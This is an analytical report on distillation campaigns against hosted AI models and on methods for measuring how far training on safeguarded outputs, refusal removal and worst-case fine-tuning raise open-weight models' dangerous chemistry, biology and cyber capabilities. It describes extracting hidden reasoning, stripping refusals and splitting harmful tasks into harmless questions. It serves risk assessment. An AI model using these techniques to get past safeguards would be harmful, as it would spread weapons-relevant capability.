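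Anthropic published its accusations against three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, on 23 February. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic accused Moonshot again in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. On 30 September OpenAI published an account of activity it had seen in July, and The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the main figures.

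| Accuser and date | Accused | Volume alleged | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 23 February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 23 February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 23 February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 10 June | Operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory | Over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, 22 April to 5 June | Euronext |
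| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | Almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days | Tom's Hardware |
| OpenAI, 30 September | People associated with Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" of the activity | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July; related activity by over 15,000 users | The Tribune |

The three February campaigns together involved over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 accounts. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its letter, called the Alibaba campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". That campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. OpenAI's figure of 16,000 requests is far smaller, but it covers only those that matched one pattern on two days.

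The operators in OpenAI's report were trying to obtain the reasoning that OpenAI's models produce while working on a task, which the company withholds from users. An assessor who assumes that people can train only on permitted outputs may therefore underestimate what some of them can obtain.

The campaigns mostly fit the pattern of commercial copying. Anthropic says that the three companies it accused in February sought reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. The Alibaba campaign targeted software engineering and multi-step reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic is right, other companies can start collecting a new model's outputs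 for training almost as soon as it launches.

#### Who was responsible

Anthropic says it identified the three companies in February with "high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to rely partly on its word. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming people linked to Moonshot, and declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI also says it is unclear whether all the activity came from one actor.

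Others have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation, according to Just Security. In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies and traced DeepSeek's activity back to at least late 2024, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. These accounts make it harder to dismiss the claim that large campaigns have taken place as one competitor's complaint.

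In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to the security company Aviatrix. Moonshot denied that month that it had created K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. The denial came before the September accusations, so it doesn't address them directly. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it "too early" to judge whether K3 had been distilled from OpenAI's models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter, according to Euronext.

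Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, before the activity OpenAI reported peaked on 24 and 25 July. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to help train K3, but only the low-volume activity earlier in the month could have contributed to K3 as released, unless there was earlier collection that OpenAI didn't report.

#### How much the copying explains

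The companies' figures count requests, but an assessor needs to know how much those requests improved the other laboratory's model. They help only if the answers are useful, the laboratory trains on them, and its model ends up better than it would have been otherwise. Anthropic came closest to seeing the whole process with MiniMax, because it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but it didn't say how much the model had improved. OpenAI described the July attempts as "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate, according to Tom's Hardware.

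Anthropic nevertheless claims that the accused laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, was more cautious in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She told the senators on 22 April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies using distillation, and that it clearly helped them to some extent. But she said it was unclear from public information how much it helped, and thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they could follow American companies so quickly.

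Toner argues that distillation mostly supplies training data, which lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building a model. It can't copy a whole model, which would require stealing the weights, and the developer still needs chips, training methods and people who know how to use them. She also thinks that Chinese researchers are innovative, and that companies can obtain American secrets in other ways, such as hacking or recruiting insiders.

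I find Toner's position easier to defend on the public evidence. Anthropic may know things it hasn't published, but it competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports export controls on chips, and argues that people who don't know about the distillation will wrongly take these companies' progress as proof that the controls don't work. That gives it a reason to emphasise distillation. The Alibaba and OpenAI reports came after Toner's testimony, and they describe more alleged attempts but don't measure what anyone gained.

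The evidence linking distilled models to weapons and attacks is weaker still. Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories could put copied abilities into military and surveillance systems, and that publishing the models would multiply the danger. OpenAI similarly warns that a new model could be trained without the original's safeguards. These warnings are reasonable, but none of these accounts describes anyone using a distilled model to build a weapon or carry out an attack.

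The reports justify assuming that a large rival laboratory can get millions of answers, even where the service isn't officially available. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude in China. For a small malicious group, an assessor should start from the number of answers an ordinary customer could collect and check whether training on that many would help with the harmful task.

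## Measuring what a second model gains

Testers can directly measure whether permitted outputs make another model better at a harmful task by training an open-weight model on them and testing it before and after. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that such training raised open-weight models' scores on questions about dangerous chemistry. The size of the gain is harder to establish because it depends on what the testers compare and how they grade the answers.

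### The share of the gap that training closes

The assessor needs three scores on the same test. Let $W$ be the original student's score, $F$ the student's score after training, and $S$ the teacher's score without its safeguards. The *performance gap recovered* is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{F - W}{S - W}.$$

In the earlier invented example, the open-weight model scored 30 before training and 50 after it, and the hosted model scored 80 without its safeguards. Training closed 20 points of the 50-point gap, so the performance gap recovered was 40%. Zero means the student gained nothing, and a negative result means training made it worse. A result above 100% means the student outscored the teacher.

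The original student should be a version that doesn't refuse. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score regardless of its knowledge, so training that only reduced its refusals would look like a gain in knowledge. Kaunismaa and colleagues avoided this by starting from versions of the open-weight models that others had already modified not to refuse.

The teacher's score can also be wrong. A developer can test its own model with the safeguards switched off, but outside researchers have to bypass them, which may make its answers worse. If the teacher in the example scored only 70 for this reason, the gap would shrink to 40 points and the share recovered would rise to 50%, even though the student had learned the same amount.

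An assessor can't tell how dangerous a student is from the percentage of the gap it recovered, even if that percentage is accurate. Suppose the teacher scores 80, and training raises one student from 10 to 38 and another from 70 to 74. Both have recovered 40% of the gap between their original score and the teacher's. The first gained seven times as many points, but the second was already more dangerous before training than the first is now. If a capability threshold lies at 72, only the second student crosses it. An assessor should therefore publish the teacher's score and the student's scores before and after training, along with the percentage.

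Kaunismaa and colleagues calculate the share of the gap between student and teacher that training closes on each task, then average the shares. This gives a lot of weight to tasks where the student started close to the teacher. Suppose the teacher scores 70 on each of two tasks, and the student goes from 20 to 30 on one and from 60 to 68 on the other. The shares are 20% and 80%, which average 50%, but the student gained 18 points of the combined 60-point gap, or 30%.

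### Separating the teacher's contribution from other causes

Fine-tuning can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the teacher. To check for this, Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained the same students in two other ways, each with roughly the same amount of text.

One control was a student trained on open chemistry textbooks. If the textbooks work as well as the teacher's answers, access to the teacher adds little, because anyone can download the books. The other control was a student trained on its own outputs. A model can't learn new facts from itself, but it may become more consistent or get used to the answer format that scores well on the test. A gain in this control would show that the training procedure was responsible.

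Suppose an open-weight model with its refusals removed scores 25 before further training. It scores 24 after training on its own outputs, 30 after training on textbooks and 50 after training on the service's permitted outputs. The last score is 25 points above the starting score, but textbooks alone would have added 5 points, so the service added 20.

Answer length is another possible cause. Longer answers tend to score higher because they contain more detail, which makes them more likely to include what the grader is looking for. A student model that learns to write longer answers from its teacher can therefore score higher without gaining any knowledge. Kaunismaa and colleagues kept answer lengths similar in all but one of their experiments by asking each model for a certain length and excluding answers that were much too long or short. They also found that imitating the teacher's style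 wasn't enough to explain the gain.

These two controls may overstate how much the service adds. The textbooks ran from high-school to undergraduate level, so a group with more advanced public material might do better without the service. Neither control used a strong open-weight model as the teacher. If such a model's answers train the student nearly as well, a new safeguarded service makes less difference than the comparison with textbooks suggests. An assessor deciding whether to launch a service should also run a control with an open-weight teacher.

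### How much the students gained

Kaunismaa and colleagues trained four open-weight models. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as teacher, the largest Llama model recovered 38.8% of the gap and the smallest 24.7%. Training on textbooks or on the student's own outputs gave small gains or made scores worse, so most of the improvement came from the teacher's answers, at least compared with these two alternatives.

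Further experiments with the largest Llama model varied the teacher and the kind of answers. Every percentage in the table is a share of the gap between the original Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its safeguards.

| Teacher | Answers used in training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Permitted (main experiment) | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Permitted (for comparison with forbidden answers) | 33.7% |
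| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forbidden | 50.9% |
| Claude 4 Opus | Permitted | 71.1% |

The second and third rows give an estimate of how much safeguards help. Someone limited to permitted answers got 33.7% instead of 50.9%, a reduction of about a third:

$$\frac{50.9 - 33.7}{50.9} \approx 34\%.$$

The estimate is rough because the 33.7% has a standard error of 3.6 points. Raising or lowering it by that much would change the reduction to about 27% or 41%, even if the 50.9% were exact.

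Filters could block every forbidden answer and still reduce the student's gain by only about a third, because the student can learn from the answers that remain. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than a safeguard evaluation might lead a developer to expect. To measure this effect, a developer has to train a student on each kind of answer and compare the results, because it can't estimate it from the proportion of dangerous requests that its filters block.

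Using a newer teacher affected the student's gain more than the safeguards did. Permitted answers from Claude 4 Opus gave the student a larger gain than forbidden answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 1.8 times the gain from the older model's permitted answers.

The 71.1% is the share of the gap to the older teacher's score that the student closed, not the share of the gap to Claude 4 Opus. Kaunismaa and colleagues kept the older teacher's score as the reference point so that they could compare results across teachers. Suppose the student started 50 points below the older teacher, and Claude 4 Opus scored 25 points above that teacher. The student would have gained about 36 points, which is 71% of the gap to the older teacher but only 47% of the gap to Claude 4 Opus.

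The average also hides large differences between tasks. On one of the eight, the Llama model recovered about 180% of the gap with help from a recent teacher, so it outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That result alone adds about 22.5 percentage points to the average. It could reflect a large gain in ability or a small initial gap, and an assessor would need the separate scores to tell which.

None of these figures is an upper limit. The Frontier Model Forum says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs a malicious actor can get and how much computing power is available for training.

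### Graders that reward the wrong answers

Every score in the formula comes from a grader, and different graders can score the same answers very differently. Kaunismaa and colleagues used two automatic methods. Keyword scoring counts how many technical terms from a prepared list appear in an answer. In what they call anchored comparison, a language model compares an answer with reference answers on three or four important parts of the task, checking for accuracy, detail and steps that make sense together.

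The largest Llama model recovered 61.5% of the gap by keyword scoring and 38.8% by the comparison method. The researchers tested both methods to see which was more believable.

| Test of the grader | Keyword scoring | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that lowered the score | 10.5% | 50.9% |
| Agreement with experts about which answer was better | 75% | 88% |

(The 50.9% here has nothing to do with the 50.9% for training on forbidden answers. The two figures happen to be the same.)

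In the first test, the researchers used a language model to add realistic mistakes to good answers. Keyword scoring missed nearly nine in ten of the mistakes, because an answer can contain all the right terms and still be wrong. The comparison method missed about half.

For the second, chemical weapons experts judged 120 pairs of answers, covering four of the eight tasks. Keyword scoring agreed with the experts 75% of the time, only slightly more often than always choosing the longer answer, which agreed 72% of the time. Guessing would agree about half the time. The length control therefore matters, because a student could have improved its score considerably just by writing more.

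In a third test, the researchers graded published, expert-checked procedures for harmless chemistry. Keyword scoring rated these correct procedures about the same as answers from Llama, a much weaker model. Both contained about 40% of the expected terms, while Claude's answers contained 82%. The comparison method ranked the published procedures first, at 4.6 out of 8, followed by Claude at 2.6 and Llama at 0.8.

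One likely reason is that the keywords came from another Claude model's answers. A student trained on Claude's answers may pick up Claude's vocabulary and match more of the keywords, whether or not its instructions would work. The comparison method could have the same problem to a lesser degree, since the teacher wrote some of its reference answers. The experts' judgments offer some protection, because the pairs they saw included answers from the trained Llama model.

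Missing half the errors doesn't necessarily distort the performance gap recovered. Suppose a score depends only on the number of errors the grader finds. The original student makes 10, the trained student 8 and the teacher 5, so the student has closed 2 errors out of a gap of 5, or 40%. If the grader finds half of each model's errors, it counts 5, 4 and 2.5. The share is still 40%:

$$\frac{5 - 4}{5 - 2.5} = 40\%.$$

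The trouble starts when the grader misses more of one model's errors than another's. A student trained on a stronger model may learn to write confidently and plausibly, which makes its mistakes harder to spot. If the grader finds only 3 of the trained student's 8 errors, the apparent share doubles to 80%:

$$\frac{5 - 3}{5 - 2.5} = 80\%.$$

Kaunismaa and colleagues' figures for planted errors come from a strong model's answers that had been altered, so they don't show whether the grader was equally good at finding the trained student's own mistakes. An assessor could find out by having experts mark a sample of answers from all three models without knowing which model wrote each one. The experts should mark enough answers from each model to estimate the grader's error rate for each separately, since an overall rate could hide a difference between them.

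### OpenAI's study of cyber skills

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study of whether skill at cyberattacks can pass from a teacher model to a student model through harmless work. OpenAI trained one copy of the student on what users can normally see, which includes the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of software tools. It trained a second copy on the same material plus the teacher's exact reasoning, which OpenAI tries to keep hidden.

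After OpenAI's first round of fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better than the one trained on visible outputs, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI then trained both students with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what succeeds. After this, OKDIARIO reports, the student trained on the exact reasoning stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing power tested. With less, the other student did better.

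Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", meaning when the models could use more computing power per task. This fits OKDIARIO's account but leaves out the reversal at lower budgets, so someone who read only this article could reasonably think that hidden reasoning always produces the more dangerous student model.

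The reversal matters when an assessor matches a test to an attacker. A well-funded group that can run a model for a long time might benefit from the exact reasoning, while a group with a small budget might do better without it. An assessor who stopped after fine-tuning would miss this difference. Reinforcement learning also takes extra skill and money that some attackers lack.

OpenAI concludes that protecting its models' reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results support this more strongly for people with a lot of computing power than for others. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to protect the reasoning.

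Neither OKDIARIO nor Asianet Newsable gives scores from the study or reports how much either student improved over the original, untrained one. OpenAI wanted to know how much the exact reasoning adds, so it used the student trained on visible outputs as its baseline. An assessor worried about permitted outputs needs to know how much training on visible outputs improved that student.

Two sets of invented scores show why the missing figure is important.

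| | Untrained | Trained on visible outputs | Trained with exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 20 | 22 | 27 |
| Case B | 20 | 45 | 50 |

The exact reasoning adds 5 points in both cases. In case A, the student learns very little from the visible outputs, so hiding the reasoning prevents most of the transfer. In case B, the visible outputs account for 25 of the 30 points gained, so hiding the reasoning prevents only a sixth of the gain. Knowing only that one student beat the other would not distinguish the two cases. Calculating the performance gap recovered would also require the teacher's score on the same tests.

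OpenAI's study therefore adds evidence about one kind of training data, in a field other than chemistry. It doesn't provide a second estimate comparable to the 38.8%.

### From better answers to real harm

Kaunismaa and colleagues measured written answers to eight tasks. Nobody tried to carry out the instructions in a laboratory, and the student models were already fairly old when the study appeared. Each of these facts limits what we can conclude from the results about the harm someone could do today.

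The average comes from only eight tasks, and the results vary so much between them that replacing one or two could change it noticeably. All eight tasks are in chemistry, so the average doesn't measure how much a student model would gain in biology or computer security.

Newer students could gain less because they have less to learn, or more because they may be better at applying what they learn to new problems. Students' starting scores and teachers' scores have both risen since the study, so an assessor can't assume the 38.8% holds for a current pair of models and has to repeat the measurement with the best open-weight model the attacker could train.

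A more basic problem with the written format is that a partial score may be a poor guide to whether someone following the answer would succeed, because a dangerous procedure can have many steps and one serious mistake can ruin it. Suppose a task has ten steps, all ten must be right, and a model's chance of getting one step right doesn't depend on the others.

| | Each step right | All ten steps right |
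|---|---|---|
| Original student | 60% | 0.6% |
| Trained student | 80% | 10.7% |
| Teacher | 95% | 59.9% |

The trained student has recovered 57% of the gap on individual steps but only 17% on complete procedures, although its chance of producing a complete procedure has risen about eighteenfold. Someone could use these results to argue either that distillation transfers little of the teacher's ability or that it makes the student far more dangerous. The chance of a fully correct answer before and after training is more informative than either summary.

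An answer's usefulness also depends on the user. A trained chemist might notice and correct a wrong step, so an imperfect answer could still be useful. A novice might fail even with a perfect answer, for lack of practical skill, equipment or materials.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical biology tasks, using either AI models or the internet alone. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

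The participants had direct access to AI models and still didn't complete the sequence more often, which is a good reason not to treat a high score on a written test as proof that a model would help a novice in the laboratory. A student model that has recovered only part of its teacher's ability seems unlikely to help a novice more than the teacher would.

The trial doesn't show that AI models give no help, though. The percentages correspond to about four people in the AI group and five in the internet group. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The AI group also had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was significant.

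Hong and colleagues tested novices using AI models from mid-2025 on biology tasks, while Kaunismaa and colleagues tested distilled student models on written chemistry tasks. Both results can be right, because training on permitted outputs may make a model write better instructions that most novices still can't follow. Hong and colleagues' trial provides little evidence about experienced people, who have more of the practical skill that the novices lacked, or about the more capable models released since.

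A more direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers could give one group the original student model, another the trained student and a third only the internet, and ask everyone to carry out harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. The difference between the first two groups would estimate how much training on the teacher's answers helped people complete the tasks. If about 6% of people finish without the trained student, each group would need roughly 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 12%. Researchers could detect smaller improvements with fewer people by recording how far each participant gets, provided they choose the intermediate steps before the trial begins.

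## Testing an open-weight model before release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can change them. The developer therefore has to judge the release by the most dangerous model others could make from those weights, and prompting the published version doesn't measure that. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, considers prompting tests useful for open-weight models but points out that auditors can't use them to assess the risks of modification. It recommends worst-case tests that account for adversarial fine-tuning.

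Let $s(M)$ be the published model's score on a dangerous task. Let $A$ be the set of all changes a particular actor could make to the model, and $T$ the smaller set of changes that the testers tried. Both sets include leaving the model as it is. Then, apart from measurement error,

$$s(M) \;\le\; \max_{a \in T} s(a(M)) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} s(a(M)).$$

The developer needs to know how capable the model could become at harmful tasks after an attacker modifies it. Testing the published version measures only its capabilities before any modification. Worst-case fine-tuning, in which testers train the model to be as harmful as they can, gives a better estimate. This is still a lower bound, because an attacker may find a change that the testers didn't try, such as training the model on the permitted outputs of another company's model.

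### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

One of the most detailed public examples is OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was nowhere near the "High" threshold for it.

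The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They then used reinforcement learning to improve one copy's skill in biology and another's in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing power, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

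On one set of long questions about biological threats, the published model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more skilled. An assessor who took the original 0 as a measure of ability would have badly underestimated what someone could do with the weights.

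| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted o3 model | One point ahead on one of four internal tests, behind on the other three; about level on average in four outside tests | Behind on security puzzles; both scored 0% on simulated network attacks without hints |
| Open-weight models from other companies | Generally the strongest, though often by little; about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing in the outside tests | No comparison |

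The four outside tests came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. The extra training improved scores on professional-level cybersecurity puzzles only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

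#### How the results affected the decision

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3. Several open-weight models were also nearly as good at biology as gpt-oss was before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but wouldn't significantly advance what models could do. They say this conclusion contributed to the decision to publish, along with considerations of threat models and available safeguards.

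OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but tested the other companies' models without fine-tuning. This is a cautious comparison because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others. The result still depends on how well OpenAI brought out gpt-oss's abilities. Wallace and colleagues accept that they may not have done this fully, because their training sets were small, their software tools were basic and they didn't try restoring the biology data that OpenAI had removed from the model's original training.

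Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. They used that version to represent the most biological help an attacker could get from a hosted service, including by splitting a harmful task into harmless questions. The comparison is between using o3 and using gpt-oss, so it also leaves out what someone could get by training gpt-oss on a stronger service's answers.

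#### Training on stronger models' answers

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on some outputs from its own stronger models. Part of the biology training data came from o3, but the published results don't separate the effect of the o3 data from that of the other data. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on solutions from an unreleased precursor to o3, but gpt-oss's scores didn't improve.

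This is evidence that distillation does not always help. OpenAI had more access to the teacher than an outsider would, yet the student did not measurably improve. Kaunismaa and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains in chemistry. One likely reason is that their chemistry tasks tested written answers, whereas gpt-oss failed security puzzles mostly because it used its time poorly, misused its tools or stopped too early. The student also had less to learn because it had already been trained extensively in working through tasks.

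The cybersecurity result provides little evidence about the effect of training on answers from a teacher far more capable than the student. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology when it published gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues don't report training gpt-oss on that system's answers. They also couldn't have tested the effect of answers from later models.

#### METR's review

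OpenAI asked outside specialists to comment on its methods before it ran the tests on gpt-oss. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR marked six as urgent and thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed all six. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on bringing out the model's abilities, compared with two of the six on further tests and benchmarks.

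During the review, METR asked for extra checks on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. This test mattered a lot because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests that METR considered. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, so a model that scored below o3 wasn't necessarily far below High.

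OpenAI didn't publish clear criteria for when a model counts as High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share the thresholds or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3 on a particular test, but not how close either model came to the High threshold.

OpenAI also required METR's recommendations to use data that OpenAI could get and to be feasible within 14 working days. OpenAI didn't ask METR to consider groups with more resources than its imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. Such groups matter because malicious users could download the models they publish.

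### How far open models have moved since

Wallace and colleagues found that every model they evaluated in 2025 was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity, and warned that even small open models might eventually reach High. Open models have improved quickly since then. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, a US government testing centre, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Beijing company Z.ai released it on 16 June. CAISI found its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February.

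The strongest hosted models were still well ahead. On ExploitBench, which tests turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved none of the long tasks in two test sets, though it often completed the early stages. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between leading open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

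GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks because of its cyber abilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), say it can build complete attacks on software without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

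The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, partly by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. OpenAI tried something similar on gpt-oss in 2025 and gained almost nothing. Z.ai started from a stronger model and probably had more time and data, so its success doesn't prove that an attacker could have done the same. But it shows that fine-tuning can make a published model much more capable, and that OpenAI's result is a poor guide to how much a newer model could gain.

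#### Refusals in GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also tested GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks that could have both harmless and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

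CAISI gave 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building attacks without an openly malicious purpose. The wording of a task can therefore make a large difference to whether the model refuses, and SaferAI's finding applies to the kinds of tasks it set.

Both results concern the model as published. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals. CAISI didn't test a version with the refusals removed. Refusals may still deter someone who can only type prompts, but an assessor can learn almost nothing from them about what a skilled group could do.

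#### How many developers test for modification

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, who work with the American research institute RAND, argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026) that existing testing methods mostly suit closed models and don't account for the distinct risks of publishing weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models and reviewed how developers tested 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family, about 3% of the sample, met all four of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

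A family that met none of them isn't necessarily dangerous, since many open-weight models may be too weak to pose a serious threat. But for most releases, an assessor can't expect to find the evidence these approaches would provide. The lack of evidence also makes it harder to compare a new release with existing models, because someone first has to fine-tune and test the existing ones.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

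A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material instead of training it to refuse requests. Large language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses enormous collections of text. The developer removes documents on dangerous subjects from this text. An attacker who then trains away the model's refusals should find that it knows less about those subjects.

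The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons. Removing material on a whole field of science or engineering seems to give protection that survives later fine-tuning, but the effect seems less durable when developers filter out narrower scientific topics or try to shape behaviour by removing material such as toxic language.

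OpenAI mildly filtered gpt-oss's training data, using filters for hazardous biological material and roughly halving several biology-related data sets. To see whether this had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose training data hadn't been reduced in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well on biology, so the filtering had little visible effect.

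Wallace and colleagues suggest that, for the same reason, an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That is plausible for a model that still had about half of the material in those data sets, but less convincing for one whose developer has removed nearly everything on a subject, because it has much more to relearn.

The filtering method that O'Brien and colleagues developed in 2025 used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. In cybersecurity, defending a system takes much of the same knowledge as attacking one, and researchers don't yet know whether filtering can remove what attackers need and keep what defenders need.

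#### Permitted outputs could put the knowledge back

A filter removes documents from one model's training data, but other models may have learned from the same documents. Someone could train the filtered model on a hosted model's permitted outputs to teach it what the filter removed. This could be a particular problem for filters that cover a whole field, because they remove a lot of ordinary biology or chemistry. Most of that material is harmless, so a hosted model will readily explain it.

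The attacker could also train on textbooks or put back the missing documents, so the assessor needs to find out whether permitted outputs work better than public text. The studies of filtering described here don't measure this. A direct test would take two models that differ only in whether the developer filtered their pretraining data, then give both the same further training. These scores are invented:

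| Further training | Filtered model | Unfiltered model | Points of protection left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Public textbooks | 20 | 42 | 22 |
| Permitted outputs | 38 | 50 | 12 |

In this example, training on permitted outputs shrinks the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 25 points to 12, while training on textbooks shrinks it very little. The filter still helps, but a developer who tested it only against textbooks would think it much stronger than it is.

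### Training the candidate on permitted outputs

Developers should include the permitted outputs of the strongest available services in worst-case fine-tuning, whether or not they have filtered the model's training data. In the earlier invented scores, a new open-weight model reached 45 after worst-case fine-tuning and 55 after training on permitted outputs. If the developer's capability threshold were 50, only the test with permitted outputs would show that the model exceeds it.

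The developer would start with a copy of the candidate model that no longer refuses requests and train it on answers from services with their normal safeguards on. If the teacher were an unguarded internal model, the test would also measure the effect of forbidden answers. After this training, the copy should get the same reinforcement learning as in an ordinary worst-case test, because OpenAI's later study of cyber skills found that this step can change the result. The developer would also need controls trained on public text and on an open-weight teacher's answers.

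#### Cost

Testing three services separately in two subjects, with three repetitions of each, would take 18 training runs, not counting any runs for comparison. A developer can save money by first training on all the services' answers together. That is enough to decide whether the candidate is too dangerous to publish, provided that mixing the answers doesn't make the training less effective. The developer would need to test the services separately only to find out which of them was responsible for a gain.

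Besides paying for computing power, a laboratory needs people to collect specialised data and check that automatic graders aren't giving good marks to plausible but wrong answers. A small laboratory with a weak model might reasonably begin with a cheaper version of the test and continue only if the scores come close to a threshold.

#### Permission

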